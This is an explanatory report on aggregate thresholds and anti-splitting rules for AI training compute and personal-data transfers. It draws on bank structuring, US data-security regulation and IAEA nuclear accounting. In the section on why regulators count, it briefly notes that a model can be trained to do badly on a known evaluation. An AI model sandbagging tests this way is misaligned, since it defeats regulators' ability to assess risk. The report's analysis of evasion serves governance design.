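# Aggregate volume thresholds and anti-splitting rules for transfers of frontier AI models and datasets

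## What aggregate thresholds are and why they invite splitting

An aggregate threshold is a quantity that triggers a legal duty when several transactions, or several stages in training an AI model, together reach it. The European Union uses a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model to decide which AI developers must do extra safety work. The United States restricts transfers of sensitive personal data to certain foreign recipients once the data cover enough people. Because the duty does not apply below the threshold, companies have a reason to split a transfer or training run, which means dividing it so that each part stays below the threshold.

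Lawmakers respond with anti-splitting rules. Some, called aggregation rules, add transactions together regardless of why they were divided. Others, called evasion bans, forbid arrangements whose purpose or effect is to stay below the threshold.

### Models, data and the ways they change hands

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Like other AI models, it consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers train a model by having computers process a dataset, which may contain text, images, medical records or any other digital data, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. Training a large model is expensive, but anyone who has the finished weights can run and copy the model without repeating the training.

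Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's performance, in operations per second, would then be the car's speed. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a training run of 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) would occupy around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days.

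The holder of a model or dataset can give someone a copy, but then has no technical means of getting it back. A licence grants permission to use the model or dataset on stated terms, with or without a copy. With remote access, the user sends questions to a model or looks up records in a database that stays on someone else's computers. Companies also rent out computing power this way, and Heim and Egan noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that the provider can restrict or shut off such access at any stage.

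Access alone may bring a deal under the law. The law firm Jackson Lewis illustrates the US data rule with an American company that hires a data-processing contractor at least half owned by a resident of China. The rule covers the contract because it involves access to the data, even if the contractor keeps no copy.

### Why regulators count

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives several reasons for regulators not to start by testing each model for dangerous abilities. Evaluators have no standard method, so two of them may reach different verdicts on the same model. A developer can also train a model to do badly on a known test. And the results come late, after the developer has built the model.

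Compute is easier to handle because developers have to plan it before training begins, so they can tell in advance whether the law will apply. Cloud companies bill customers for the hours they use chips, so an inspector can check the figure afterwards. A high threshold also spares small actors without a separate exemption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and a university laboratory is unlikely to spend that much. A threshold based on the number of people in a dataset has similar advantages, because the sender and the inspector can both count them and neither has to guess what the recipient will do with the records.

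Although convenient, the quantity is only a proxy for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which took very little compute compared with a frontier language model. Specialised biological models can be risky at that scale. The article also reports that improvements made after the main training run can match the effect of a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. It therefore treats the threshold as a filter that selects models for closer scrutiny, which seems the right way to treat all of these thresholds.

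According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and models below the threshold stay harmless. Splitting threatens the first condition. If a developer can spread a large run over many small clusters, the run may use just as much compute in total without any single cluster attracting attention.

### One transaction or a running total

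Suppose a law requires a permit to export records on more than 1,000 people. A firm sends a buyer records on 400 people in January, another 400 in April and another 400 in September.

If the threshold applies to each transaction, the firm never needs a permit, because each shipment is well below 1,000. If it applies to a running total over twelve months, the total is 400 after January and 800 after April. The September shipment would bring it to 1,200, so the firm needs a permit before sending it.

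The US data rule uses a running total. Its definition of *bulk* in the Code of Federal Regulations covers data whose quantity reaches the threshold at any point in the preceding twelve months, "whether through a single covered data transaction ..." between the same two parties.

A rule that uses a running total must also define the window, which is the period over which transactions add up, and the pool, which is the set of senders, recipients or affiliates (companies under common control) whose transactions are counted together. In the example, if a firm delayed its third shipment until the following February, its total would be 800 again, because the January records would have dropped out of the window. If a sister company sent the third batch instead, it might start from zero. A running total therefore leaves less room for splitting than a per-transaction threshold, but doesn't eliminate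 it. It also requires honest firms to keep a tally of shipments that are individually far too small to matter.

### From bank counters to training runs

The idea of splitting comes from banking. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and some customers split their transactions to avoid being reported. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a proposal for identity checks on large cloud customers, describes how this practice spread. Regulators barely enforced the reporting duty between 1972 and 1985, and banks largely ignored it. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston, reports rose sharply, and so did evasive behaviour by customers. On this account, evasion became common only when crossing the threshold began to have consequences, more than a decade after it was introduced. The same may well happen with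 AI thresholds, so an absence of splitting in the first few years would be weak evidence that nobody will split later.

A June 1988 administrative ruling, reprinted in the FDIC's *Appendix A to Part 103* (2002), addresses this problem. In it, a teller notices the same person coming in every day to buy between $9,000 and $9,900 of cashier's checks with cash. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, gives the example of a man who sells his truck for $15,000 in cash. He deposits $7,500 in the morning and takes the other $7,500 to a different employee later that day, hoping to avoid the report. Although the money is legitimate, he is at fault for splitting the deposit for that purpose.

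Bankers and prosecutors call this structuring. The 2023 proposal applied the term to AI and warned that developers might break a compute-intensive project into sub-projects that each fall below a reporting threshold. Heim and colleagues drew the same comparison in 2024, and it has since become common. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) uses the term "compute structuring", as do Seferis and Fist (2026) in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Seferis and Fist apply it to disguising a training run as another kind of computing job as well as to splitting.

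The comparison with bank deposits fits datasets well. Two files of 500 records contain what one file of 1,000 contains, just as two deposits of $7,500 make $15,000, and dividing the file takes almost no effort. The comparison fits training runs less well because the parts have to work together. Either each stage starts from the weights that the previous one produced, or separate clusters must keep exchanging updates.

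Heim and colleagues add an argument from scale. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the training compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a developer who wanted to split a next-generation run would need more than ten cloud providers, and few companies in the world can supply computing power on that scale. I find no flaw in the arithmetic

, but it depends on each provider adding up the accounts of its own customers, since otherwise the parts could all run in one place. The protection is also strong only for models far above the threshold, because a model that needs slightly more than the permitted amount would have to be split into only two parts.

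Moving the threshold does not remove the incentive to split either, because some customers will want to stay just under it wherever it is set. In September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order that lowers the cash-reporting threshold to $1,000 for money-transfer and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. According to the National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026), it also encouraged those businesses to report transactions that customers appeared to have split to stay under $1,000. Two weeks later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the department might raise the general thresholds to relieve small banks, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A lower threshold catches more transactions but also burdens more people who have done nothing wrong.

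### What splitting is not

Many small transactions are innocent. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday, and warns bank staff not to assume structuring before they look at the account's history and the nature of the deposits. A shop with steady takings could produce this pattern. Similarly, a hospital might send a foreign research partner a few dozen records a month because that is how many patients it sees. An aggregation rule would still cover the hospital if the total were high enough, but an evasion ban would apply only if someone could show a forbidden purpose or effect.

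A firm that planned to send records on 1,200 people and sends 900, with no more to follow, has reduced the total rather than split it. It has complied with the law, even if the threshold was its only reason for sending less. So has a developer who trains a smaller model. Improved algorithms are a harder problem for regulators. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research which found that, for language models, they have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. A developer can therefore stay below a fixed threshold and still build a model that would once have required far more compute and may be just as dangerous. Adding transactions together doesn't solve this, because nothing has been left out of the total, so the regulator has to change the threshold.

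False reporting means giving a wrong figure or leaving one out. US bank law distinguishes it from structuring, and the FFIEC lists causing a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement as a separate violation. Someone who splits transactions may never lie, because each deposit slip or invoice for computing time is accurate and only the total is missing from the record. An auditor who checks every document against the facts will find a false report but can still miss a split. A developer may also do both, for example by opening accounts under invented names.

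### Thresholds in force

The table gives a selection of thresholds in force in October 2026 and omits others, such as China's for exports of personal data. The US data figures come from the regulation as it stood in May 2025. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) introduced them, and they took effect on 8 April 2025, according to *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, CU Anschutz's guide for its researchers. The table also omits two well-known figures of 10²⁶ operations because neither is law. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that contained one, and California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill that contained the other.

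| Jurisdiction | Unit | Number | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | FLOP of training compute, added up across training stages | More than 10²⁵ | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to evaluate the model, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents |
| United States | People whose genomic data a transfer covers, over 12 months | More than 100 | Ban or restrictions on certain transactions with countries of concern and persons linked to them |
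| United States | People whose biometric identifiers or other "'omic" data (on proteins, for example) a transfer covers, over 12 months | More than 1,000 | Same |
| United States | Devices whose precise location a transfer covers, over 12 months | More than 1,000 | Same |
| United States | Dollars in cash | More than 10,000 | Bank must file a report |
| United States, parts of Texas and New Mexico | Dollars in cash, at money services businesses | 1,000 to 10,000 | Business must file a report, until 1 March 2027 |

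## What is counted, for whom and over what period

Lawmakers have to define what is counted, which parties' transfers are added together and over what period before anyone can calculate a running total. These definitions determine whether a firm that ships three batches of 400 records needs a permit.

Give every transaction a number i. Let qᵢ be its quantity in the chosen unit, such as people or kilograms, and tᵢ its date. The running total on date t is then

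A(t) = Σ qᵢ

where the sum takes in every transaction whose parties belong to the pool and whose date tᵢ falls within the window ending at t. The legal duty begins when A(t) reaches the threshold T. In the earlier example T was 1,000 people, the pool was one firm and one buyer, and the window was twelve months. Splitting succeeds when it keeps a transaction out of this sum, or when the unit gives the transaction a smaller number than its risk deserves.

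### The unit

Adding quantities together makes sense only if the parts together pose the same risk as the whole. Nuclear material meets this condition, since two containers with 4 kg of plutonium each hold as much as one container with 8 kg. Some of the oldest and most detailed rules on running totals also cover nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert material from civil nuclear plants to weapons, and its model agreement with those states shows how to add up materials that are not equally dangerous.

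Under that text, a state may ask to exempt from inspection up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium counts for less, depending on its enrichment, the share of uranium-235 that bomb makers need. At 20% enrichment or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a kilogram of 90% uranium counts as 0.9 kg. Below 20%, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram of 4% uranium counts as only 0.008 kg. Both formulas count a kilogram of 20% uranium as 0.2 kg, so a state gains nothing by moving material slightly across the line. If a law set a separate threshold for each kind of data and had no way to convert one kind into another, a sender could ship an amount just under every threshold.

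Two halves of a dataset also add up to the whole, apart from people who appear in both. For files A and B, the number of different people is

|A ∪ B| = |A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|

where the last term is the number of people in both files. If each file covers 600 people and 300 appear in both, the recipient has data on 900 people. A simple sum gives 1,200, which would cross a threshold of 1,000.

The simple sum is easy to compute, but it can badly overstate the number of people. A clinic that sends monthly updates on the same 100 patients would be counted as sending data on 1,200 people in a year. To count different people, the sender has to compare each new file with all the earlier ones in the window. This requires keeping a list of whose data it has sent, which creates a new privacy risk, and the comparison may be impossible if the sender has removed names and other identifiers. A reasonable compromise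 would be to use the simple sum unless the sender can prove an overlap, since the sender has the records and a reason to produce them.

Counting people also misses added detail about the same people. If a sender first supplies addresses for 900 people and later adds their diagnoses and movements, the count stays at 900, although the recipient has learned much more about each of them. A law could count records instead, but then a hospital might cross the threshold by sending many blood-test results for a few patients. The better unit depends on whether lawmakers worry more about how many people a foreign buyer can look up or how much it can learn about each one.

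Limiting the number of transfers does not work for model weights. If a law allowed a developer to send out nine copies of a model and required a permit for the tenth, the first recipient could make the tenth copy itself. A limit on total bytes would cover a file sent in pieces, but the natural limit would be the size of one complete copy, so the law would again either permit or forbid the transfer. A compute threshold can still help to decide which models need a permit, but not how many transfers of a given model are safe.

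### The pool

Suppose the law sets a separate threshold, T, for each pair of sender and recipient. Three senders and two recipients form six pairs, and each pair can transfer just under T without triggering the duty, for a total of almost 6T. If the recipients then share what they have received, one of them may end up with nearly six times the threshold. A fourth sender would add almost 2T more.

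The table compares wider pools for the same five parties. All the amounts are upper limits that the parties can approach but not reach.

| Pool | Amount the parties can move | Who can keep the total | Burden on honest parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of sender and recipient | 6T | Sender or recipient | Each keeps a tally per partner |
| Each sender, with all its recipients | 3T | Sender | A hospital with many small research partners may cross the threshold although no partner receives much |
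| Each recipient, with all its senders | 2T | Recipient | A sender may cross the threshold because of strangers' shipments |
| Each pair of corporate groups | T if the senders share one owner and the recipients another; 6T if all five are unrelated | Parent companies | Firms must trace ownership and collect figures from affiliates |
| Each pair of countries | T if the senders are in one country and the recipients in another | A government office | Unrelated firms use up one another's allowance |

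Adding up all transfers to the same recipient reflects the risk most closely, because the recipient can reassemble the parts. But a sender can't see what others have sent, so it has to ask the recipient, who may have a reason to understate the total, or check with a public office that keeps a register. Adding up all transfers from the same sender avoids this problem, but it treats ten small deliveries to ten unconnected universities as if one buyer had received them all.

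Corporate pools work against a company that sets up subsidiaries to obtain new allowances, but not against unrelated companies that cooperate. They also need a rule for mergers. If a group that has used 0.7T buys one that has used 0.6T, the combined total becomes 1.3T without any new transfer. Lawmakers could count both companies' past transfers from the date of the merger, or let the buyer start from zero, but the second option would let companies use takeovers to reset their totals.

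Under the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), a template for wider reporting duties, a state must report any export of more than ten metric tons of uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment and is traded for non-nuclear purposes. It must also report successive exports of less than ten tons each to the same country if they total more than ten tons in the year. For imports, the state adds up successive deliveries from all countries.

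These pools catch different patterns of transfers. If five countries each send three tons to a sixth, none of the exporters has to report, but the importer has to report 15 tons. If one country sends nine tons to each of five others, it exports 45 tons and nobody has to report, provided the recipients import nothing else. The gap may be tolerable for low-grade uranium because each recipient has less than ten tons, but it would matter more if the five were working together.

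The protocol also shows how a pooled total can miss material held in small amounts. A state reports each location that holds more than ten tons of this uranium. It then adds up the amounts at other locations that hold more than one ton, and reports the sum if it exceeds ten tons. Leaving out locations with one ton or less spares small users paperwork, but 50 tons held at 50 locations, one ton at each, would go uncounted.

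Holdings can also be pooled across countries. In the version for the European Atomic Energy Community, the IAEA adds up the smaller holdings across several member states and applies the export duty only to shipments that leave the Community. This makes it harder to avoid a threshold by splitting holdings between member states, but it removes a check on transfers between them.

A limit that pools shipments by destination country can also fail if the goods travel through a third country. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Circumstances requiring advance notification* requires advance notice of exports of more than one effective kilogram, a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment. The rule covers shipments that go "directly or indirectly" to the receiving state. It also addresses exporters who expect to make two or more shipments to the same state within any 90 days.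 An exporter therefore has to consider its planned shipments as well as its past ones, even if the first delivery is small.

### The window

A limit of T per calendar year resets at midnight on 31 December. A sender can transfer almost T in the last days of December and almost T again in the first days of January, or nearly 2T within a week. With a rolling twelve-month window, the December transfers would still count in January.

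US employment law offers a clear comparison because it lets employers choose between these methods. The eCFR regulation *Amount of leave* limits most family and medical leave to 12 weeks in a 12-month period. An employer who uses the calendar year must let an employee take 12 weeks at the end of one year and another 12 at the start of the next. SHRM's *How to Calculate the FMLA's 12-Month Period* notes that a fixed year is easy to track but permits up to 24 consecutive weeks of leave. The leave limit caps a benefit, while a transfer threshold triggers a duty, but the arithmetic is the same.

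With a rolling year, the employer counts the leave taken in the 12 months before each new day of leave. eCFR gives the example of an employee who takes four weeks of leave starting on each of 1 February, 1 June and 1 December 2008. She can take no more until 1 February 2009, when she begins to regain one day at a time as the previous year's days drop out of the window. The employer may have to redo the calculation whenever she asks for leave. A data sender would have to do the same for its shipments, using the date of each one, and might become subject to the law and then cease to be as old shipments dropped out of the window.

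Employers may also start a 12-month period on the day an employee first takes leave. This moves the problem of bunched leave from New Year to another date. Someone could take a single day at the start, save the rest for the last weeks of the period, and then begin a new period with another 12 weeks. The regulation forbids employers to change methods to avoid the law's requirements. For the same reason, a law on data transfers should fix the window itself rather than let the sender choose it.

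The US data rule uses a rolling twelve-month period, while China's rules on data exports use the calendar year. Nuclear rules also differ. The 1997 protocol refers to a total "for the year" and requires states to report these exports for the previous calendar year. If the limit follows the same calendar, a state could send another country nine tons in December and nine in January and report neither. A standard letter the IAEA circulated for governments to use adds up certain exports "within a period of twelve months", which is closer to a rolling window.

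A sender can get around both kinds of window by spreading transfers over several years. A sender who moves just under T once a year transfers about 5T in five years, whether the year is fixed or rolling. A five-year rolling window would reduce this to T, but a sender who stayed within that limit could still move about 4T in twenty years. Only a lifetime total, which never drops a transaction, stops accumulation however slow it is.

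Ordinary senders can also reach a lifetime limit. A clinic that shares data on 50 new patients a year would reach a limit of 1,000 after 20 years. Lawmakers could keep an annual limit of 1,000 and add a lifetime limit of 5,000. The clinic would then take 100 years to reach the lifetime limit, while a sender who moved 999 records a year would reach it in the sixth year. That seems a better compromise than either limit alone, but that sender could still move almost five times the annual limit before the lifetime limit applied.

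Small users can also have a separate exemption. Over 100 states with very limited amounts of nuclear material have signed IAEA small quantities protocols, which suspend many inspection procedures while the state meets certain criteria. Such an exemption saves work every year, whereas under a high threshold everyone must still keep a tally in case they reach it.

Lifetime totals are harder to keep for people than for kilograms. Under the IAEA's model agreement, states keep their nuclear records for at least five years. A plant can discard an old delivery note and still know its stock, because each inventory provides the starting figure for the next period. A running total is not enough for a lifetime count of different people, because the sender must keep the identity of every earlier patient indefinitely to know whether a patient is new.

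The model agreement also contains a limit with no time window. The exempt nuclear material in a state may not "at any time" exceed the permitted amount, so the state counts what is exempt now, however quickly it built up. Material that comes back under inspection no longer counts. The same approach would not work for data, because the sender can't take copies back. A cautious regulator would have to assume that the recipient still holds everything it ever received, so the limit would apply to a lifetime total.

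The right length for the window depends partly on how long the data remain harmful. A person's genome hardly changes, and a buyer can combine a batch from ten years ago with one from today. A phone's location ten years ago is usually less revealing. A single twelve-month window for both is easy to administer, but it suits location data much better than genomes.

### How nuclear inspectors look for slow losses

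Nuclear inspectors deal with the same problem of sudden and gradual accumulation. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The figure allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. Inspectors also consider how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The glossary's 2001 edition gives longer target times for detecting a diversion of material that takes longer to convert.

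| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Detection target in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal, not irradiated | 8 kg | 7–10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% or more), not irradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

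These targets applied where the agency had not yet concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The targets match conversion times only loosely, since a state could convert plutonium metal well within the one-month target. But the principle is useful for other thresholds. The regulator decides how often to check based on what someone could do with the material and how soon.

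Inspectors distinguish between abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and protracted diversion, in which it removes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over a material balance period (the time between two full stocktakes). Protracted diversion is the nuclear counterpart of splitting. The IAEA's inspection goal covers each separately, with frequent checks during the year for abrupt diversion and a comparison over the whole balance period for protracted diversion. A single period would not work for both, because a yearly stocktake finds an abrupt diversion too late and a monthly check may miss a gradual one.

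The goal applies to each facility separately. If a state took 2 kg of plutonium from each of four plants, it would have a significant quantity although no single plant had lost one. According to IAEA (2022), inspectors have put more emphasis on the "State as a whole" in planning their work since 2001.

To find a gradual loss, inspectors compare the records with the stock. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

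MUF = (starting stock + additions − removals) − final stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If it measures 89 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. For sealed items that inspectors can count, the MUF should be zero. Operators of plants that handle powders and liquids expect some MUF, because weighing and sampling are never exact.

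The IAEA's table of expected errors gives a standard deviation, a measure of typical error, of 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants and 1% for plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. For a separation plant that handled 800 kg of plutonium in a balance period, 1% would be 8 kg, a full significant quantity. If inspectors investigated only when the MUF exceeded two standard deviations, or 16 kg, and the errors followed a bell curve, a real loss of 8 kg would trigger an investigation only about one time in six. Lowering the limit to 8 kg would catch half of such losses, but it would also trigger investigations in about one in six periods without any loss.

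Adding up several periods helps detect gradual losses, but how much it helps depends on the kind of error. At a smaller plant where the error has a standard deviation of 1 kg per period, an abrupt loss of 8 kg would be eight standard deviations and hard to miss. If the same 8 kg were lost evenly over 16 periods, each loss of 0.5 kg would be only half a standard deviation. Random errors partly cancel out, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of periods, to 4 kg. The total loss would then be two standard deviations, enough to look suspicious, but only after all 8 kg had gone.

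Systematic errors add up rather than cancel. If a badly calibrated scale is off by 1 kg in the same direction every period, the total error after 16 periods is 16 kg, twice the loss that inspectors are looking for. Taking more measurements with the same scale would not help, so inspectors would have to test it against a known standard. A regulator who estimated training compute from chip-hours could have the same problem if they misjudged chip utilization in the same direction every month.

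Someone who diverts nuclear material can hide the loss in measurement error without falsifying the accounts. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). The missing amount appears openly in the accounts as an unexplained difference, and the diverter hopes that inspectors will blame the instruments. Very large plants are particularly hard to check because an ordinary percentage error can exceed a significant quantity.

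A stocktake can reveal a transfer only if the material is gone from where it was. This method could work for AI chips, which inspectors can count like sealed items. But copying a dataset or a set of model weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would show nothing missing, and a regulator has to rely on records of the transfers.

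## How US and Chinese law add up dataset transfers

The United States and China both restrict exports of personal data based on how many people the data describe. An American sender keeps a separate total for each foreign recipient over a rolling twelve months. A Chinese sender keeps one total across all foreign recipients, and since 2024 that total has reset every January. The same transfers can therefore trigger one law but not the other.

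### The US thresholds

The US Justice Department's Data Security Program applies to dealings with six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) and with "covered persons", who are mainly companies from those countries, their foreign employees and people who live there. The program's regulation, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (Department of Justice, 2025), covers four kinds of deal that give these recipients access to data. It bans data brokerage, which means selling data or licensing access to it. It allows the other three kinds (vendor, employment and investment agreements) if the American party follows federal security requirements and the agreement gives no access to human 'omic data (on genes, proteins and the like).

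For most data, these limits apply only to "bulk" amounts, which the regulation defines separately for each type.

| Type of data | Bulk if the total is more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data (DNA sequences, genetic test results) | 100 people |
| Other human 'omic data (on proteins, RNA or the chemical changes that regulate genes) | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers (face scans, fingerprints, voice prints) | 1,000 people |
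| Precise geolocation data (accurate to within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices |
| Personal health data | 10,000 people |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people |
| Covered personal identifiers (a name linked to a Social Security number, for example) | 100,000 people |
| Combined data | The lowest threshold that applies to any type in the set |

The Department of Justice's list of frequently asked questions, *Data Security Program* (2025), describes data that meet or exceed a threshold of 100 people, but under the regulation genomic data become bulk at 101. The regulation prevails, so a sender who followed the list would stop one person earlier than the law requires.

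Removing names or encrypting a file doesn't lower the count, because a foreign government might identify the people anyway. The definition includes no method for a sender to prove that two files cover the same people. Location data is counted by device, so someone who carries a phone and wears a smartwatch can count twice.

The combined-data rule deals with senders who stay just under several thresholds at once. Suppose a file holds health records on 1,500 people and fingerprints of 600. Neither part is bulk by itself, but the lowest threshold that applies to the set is 1,000. The health records exceed that, so on the natural reading the whole file is bulk.

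A sender can also divide a dataset by column, with names in one spreadsheet and device addresses in another. In one example in the regulation, the two spreadsheets go to two related recipients in separate transactions. The names and device addresses still count as linked if both spreadsheets contain a common item, such as an employee number. They don't count as linked just because the recipient could obtain the missing column from an unrelated company.

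The rule covers precise location data from listed government sites, and sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government personnel, in any quantity, so splitting a transfer of such data does not avoid the rule. A large quantity alone does not bring a transfer under the rule. In one of the regulation's examples, an American researcher shares bulk 'omic data with a colleague in a country of concern so that they can write a paper together. The rule does not apply because no money changes hands, so the exchange is not one of the four kinds of deal. In another example, a university in such a country funds the research with a grant that requires the researcher to hand over the data, and the rule applies.

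### One sender and one recipient

Suppose a US laboratory sells genomic data on 60 Americans to a Chinese company in March 2026 and on 50 other Americans to the same company in October. The first sale is below the threshold. The second brings the twelve-month total to 110, so the data count as bulk and the laboratory needs a licence from the Department of Justice to make that sale. If 15 of the 50 people had already been in the first file, the total would be 95 and the sale could go ahead without one. Sales before the rule took effect in April 2025 don't count, according to the Department's FAQ.

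If the second file instead goes to a sister company of the Chinese buyer, the laboratory has sent 60 people's data to one recipient and 50 to another, and neither total counts as bulk. In the preamble to the final rule, the Department of Justice (2025) explained that the thresholds apply to each entity separately, even to a parent and its subsidiary. However, a US company and its foreign branches share one total because they are legally one US person.

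The rule does add up ownership shares. A foreign company is a covered person if countries of concern or covered persons together own at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly. In the regulation's own example, a resident of China owns half of company A, which wholly owns companies B and C. B owns 20% of company D and C owns 30%. Together they own 50% of D, so D is a covered person. The Chinese resident's economic stake in D is only 25% (half of 50%), but the test does not multiply percentages down the chain. If a company is covered, all its shares in the next company count.

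So a buyer can't avoid the rule by dividing ownership among affiliates, but dividing data among them can keep each total below the threshold. The ownership test also doesn't cover companies organised only under American law. Such a company is a US person even if a resident of Venezuela owns half of it, unless the Department designates it individually.

### How the Department chose the numbers

The Department of Justice published possible ranges for the thresholds in March 2024 and asked for evidence. Commenters said which numbers they preferred but sent no data, so officials from the Justice and Commerce Departments contacted each of them. The officials did the same after the formal proposal in October 2024. According to the Department of Justice, neither round produced anything that could justify one figure over another.

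The Department therefore set the thresholds at powers of ten, according to how sensitive it judged each type of data to be. One person's genome counts as much towards the genomic threshold as the health records of 100 people or the identifiers of 1,000 people count towards theirs. The Department also found no evidence that a threshold of 100 rather than 1,000 would change the number of affected transactions or the cost of compliance.

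The preamble justifies the thresholds partly on statistical grounds, noting that a sample need not exceed 10% of a population to support conclusions about all of it. That is true, but none of the thresholds follow from it, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on how many people are in it. For a yes-or-no trait, a hundred people give a margin of error of about ten percentage points and a thousand give about three, whether the population is a city or a country. Precision improves gradually as the sample grows, with no jump at 100. The thresholds are best understood as round numbers that rank types of data by sensitivity, and the Department says it may revise them as technology changes.

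Two commenters wanted the Department to drop the twelve-month total. One said that a bank with two transactions a month, each involving financial data on 450 people, would exceed the threshold within a year. That is true if each transaction involves different people, since 24 transactions would cover 10,800 people. The Department kept the total, answering that the commenters had given no evidence about the burden on banks and that an exemption for financial services probably covers most of banks' foreign data transfers.

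The Department also argued that the thresholds have to be low because a country of concern can buy from many sellers. If 50 Americans or American companies each gave the same recipient genomic data on 99 people, the recipient would have data on nearly 5,000. This is a good reason for a low threshold, but it also shows a gap in the Department's rule, which does not limit the number of sellers.

### Evasion and resale

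Section 202.304 of the regulation forbids any transaction that "has the purpose of evading or avoiding" the rule's prohibitions, as well as attempts and conspiracies. This ban can cover transfers that the running total misses, including the laboratory's sale to the sister company. It also applies to foreigners, whereas most other prohibitions apply only to US persons.

None of the five examples attached to the ban involves dividing a quantity, but the first helps show how the ban would apply to a split sale. In that example, a data broker invites a buyer who lives in China to collect the data in the United States. The buyer is legally a US person while visiting, so the sale is technically outside the rule, but it is still illegal because the broker arranged it that way to avoid the rule. A series of sales that each stay below the threshold is also technically outside the rule, and the same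 reasoning should apply if the seller divided them to avoid it.

An example elsewhere in the regulation supports this reading. A foreign contractor hires someone from a country of concern, and the American client does not violate the rule, partly because nobody was "knowingly structuring a prohibited transaction into these multiple transactions". The example concerns a deal divided into successive steps, but the wording also fits one divided into smaller amounts. The laboratory would probably break the law if it used the sister company to stay under 100, but probably not if the two companies were running separate studies.

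Not knowing the total is a weak defence, because for most of the prohibitions a person acts "knowingly" if they knew the relevant facts or reasonably should have known them. The Department says it will consider the sender's sophistication and the dataset's size and sensitivity. A genetics company that never checks how many people's data it has sold to a customer would have difficulty arguing that it could not reasonably have known the total.

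Data can also reach a country of concern through a buyer in a third country. An American company that sells bulk genomic data to a European business must contractually forbid the buyer to resell or license the data to a country of concern or a covered person. The American company must report any known or suspected breach within 14 days of learning of it. The Department of Justice rejected commenters' request for an exception for minor or accidental breaches, reasoning that any such resale gives a country of concern or a covered person access to sensitive data. It also declined to prescribe how sellers should check on their customers, though it suggested periodic reviews.

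This duty applies only to brokerage, so the regulation doesn't require the same contract term when an American company hires a foreign contractor to process data. Except for government-related data, the duty also covers only bulk data, so a European dealer that buys a small file from each of many American sellers could build up a large collection without promising not to resell it.

### When a model counts as a dataset

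A company can also pass on personal data by passing on an AI model that has memorised them. The regulation gives two examples. In the first, the US subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, which the chatbot can reproduce in its answers. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. The licence doesn't mention the training data, and reproducing them is not the chatbot's main commercial use. The sale is still prohibited data brokerage, even if the subsidiary didn't mean to evade the rule, because it knows or should know that subscribers can obtain the data by asking the chatbot for them.

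In the second example, an American online gambling company trains an algorithm on personal identifiers to find impulsive users and show them advertisements. The US subsidiary of a company from a country of concern knows that the algorithm can reveal the identifiers. It obtains a licence to the algorithm and shares it with its parent so that the parent can extract the identifiers. The rule does not normally restrict deals between two American companies, so the example appears under the evasion ban, and the violation here depends on the subsidiary's purpose.

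Both examples depend on what data the recipient can get out of the model. The regulation defines access to include the ability to obtain, read or copy data in any form. A draft of the second example described the training data as "contained in the algorithm", but the Department of Justice removed those words after a commenter called them inaccurate. The Department also confirmed that selling access to an advertising classifier is legal if the classifier cannot reveal its training records, no matter how many people they cover.

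Because this definition of access includes the *ability* to obtain data, a subscription to the chatbot counts from the first day as access to everything the chatbot could reveal. A subscriber who retrieved one patient's record a day would collect only 365 in a year, far below the threshold of 10,000, but the threshold applies to the records available through the subscription, so there is no need to add up the individual retrievals.

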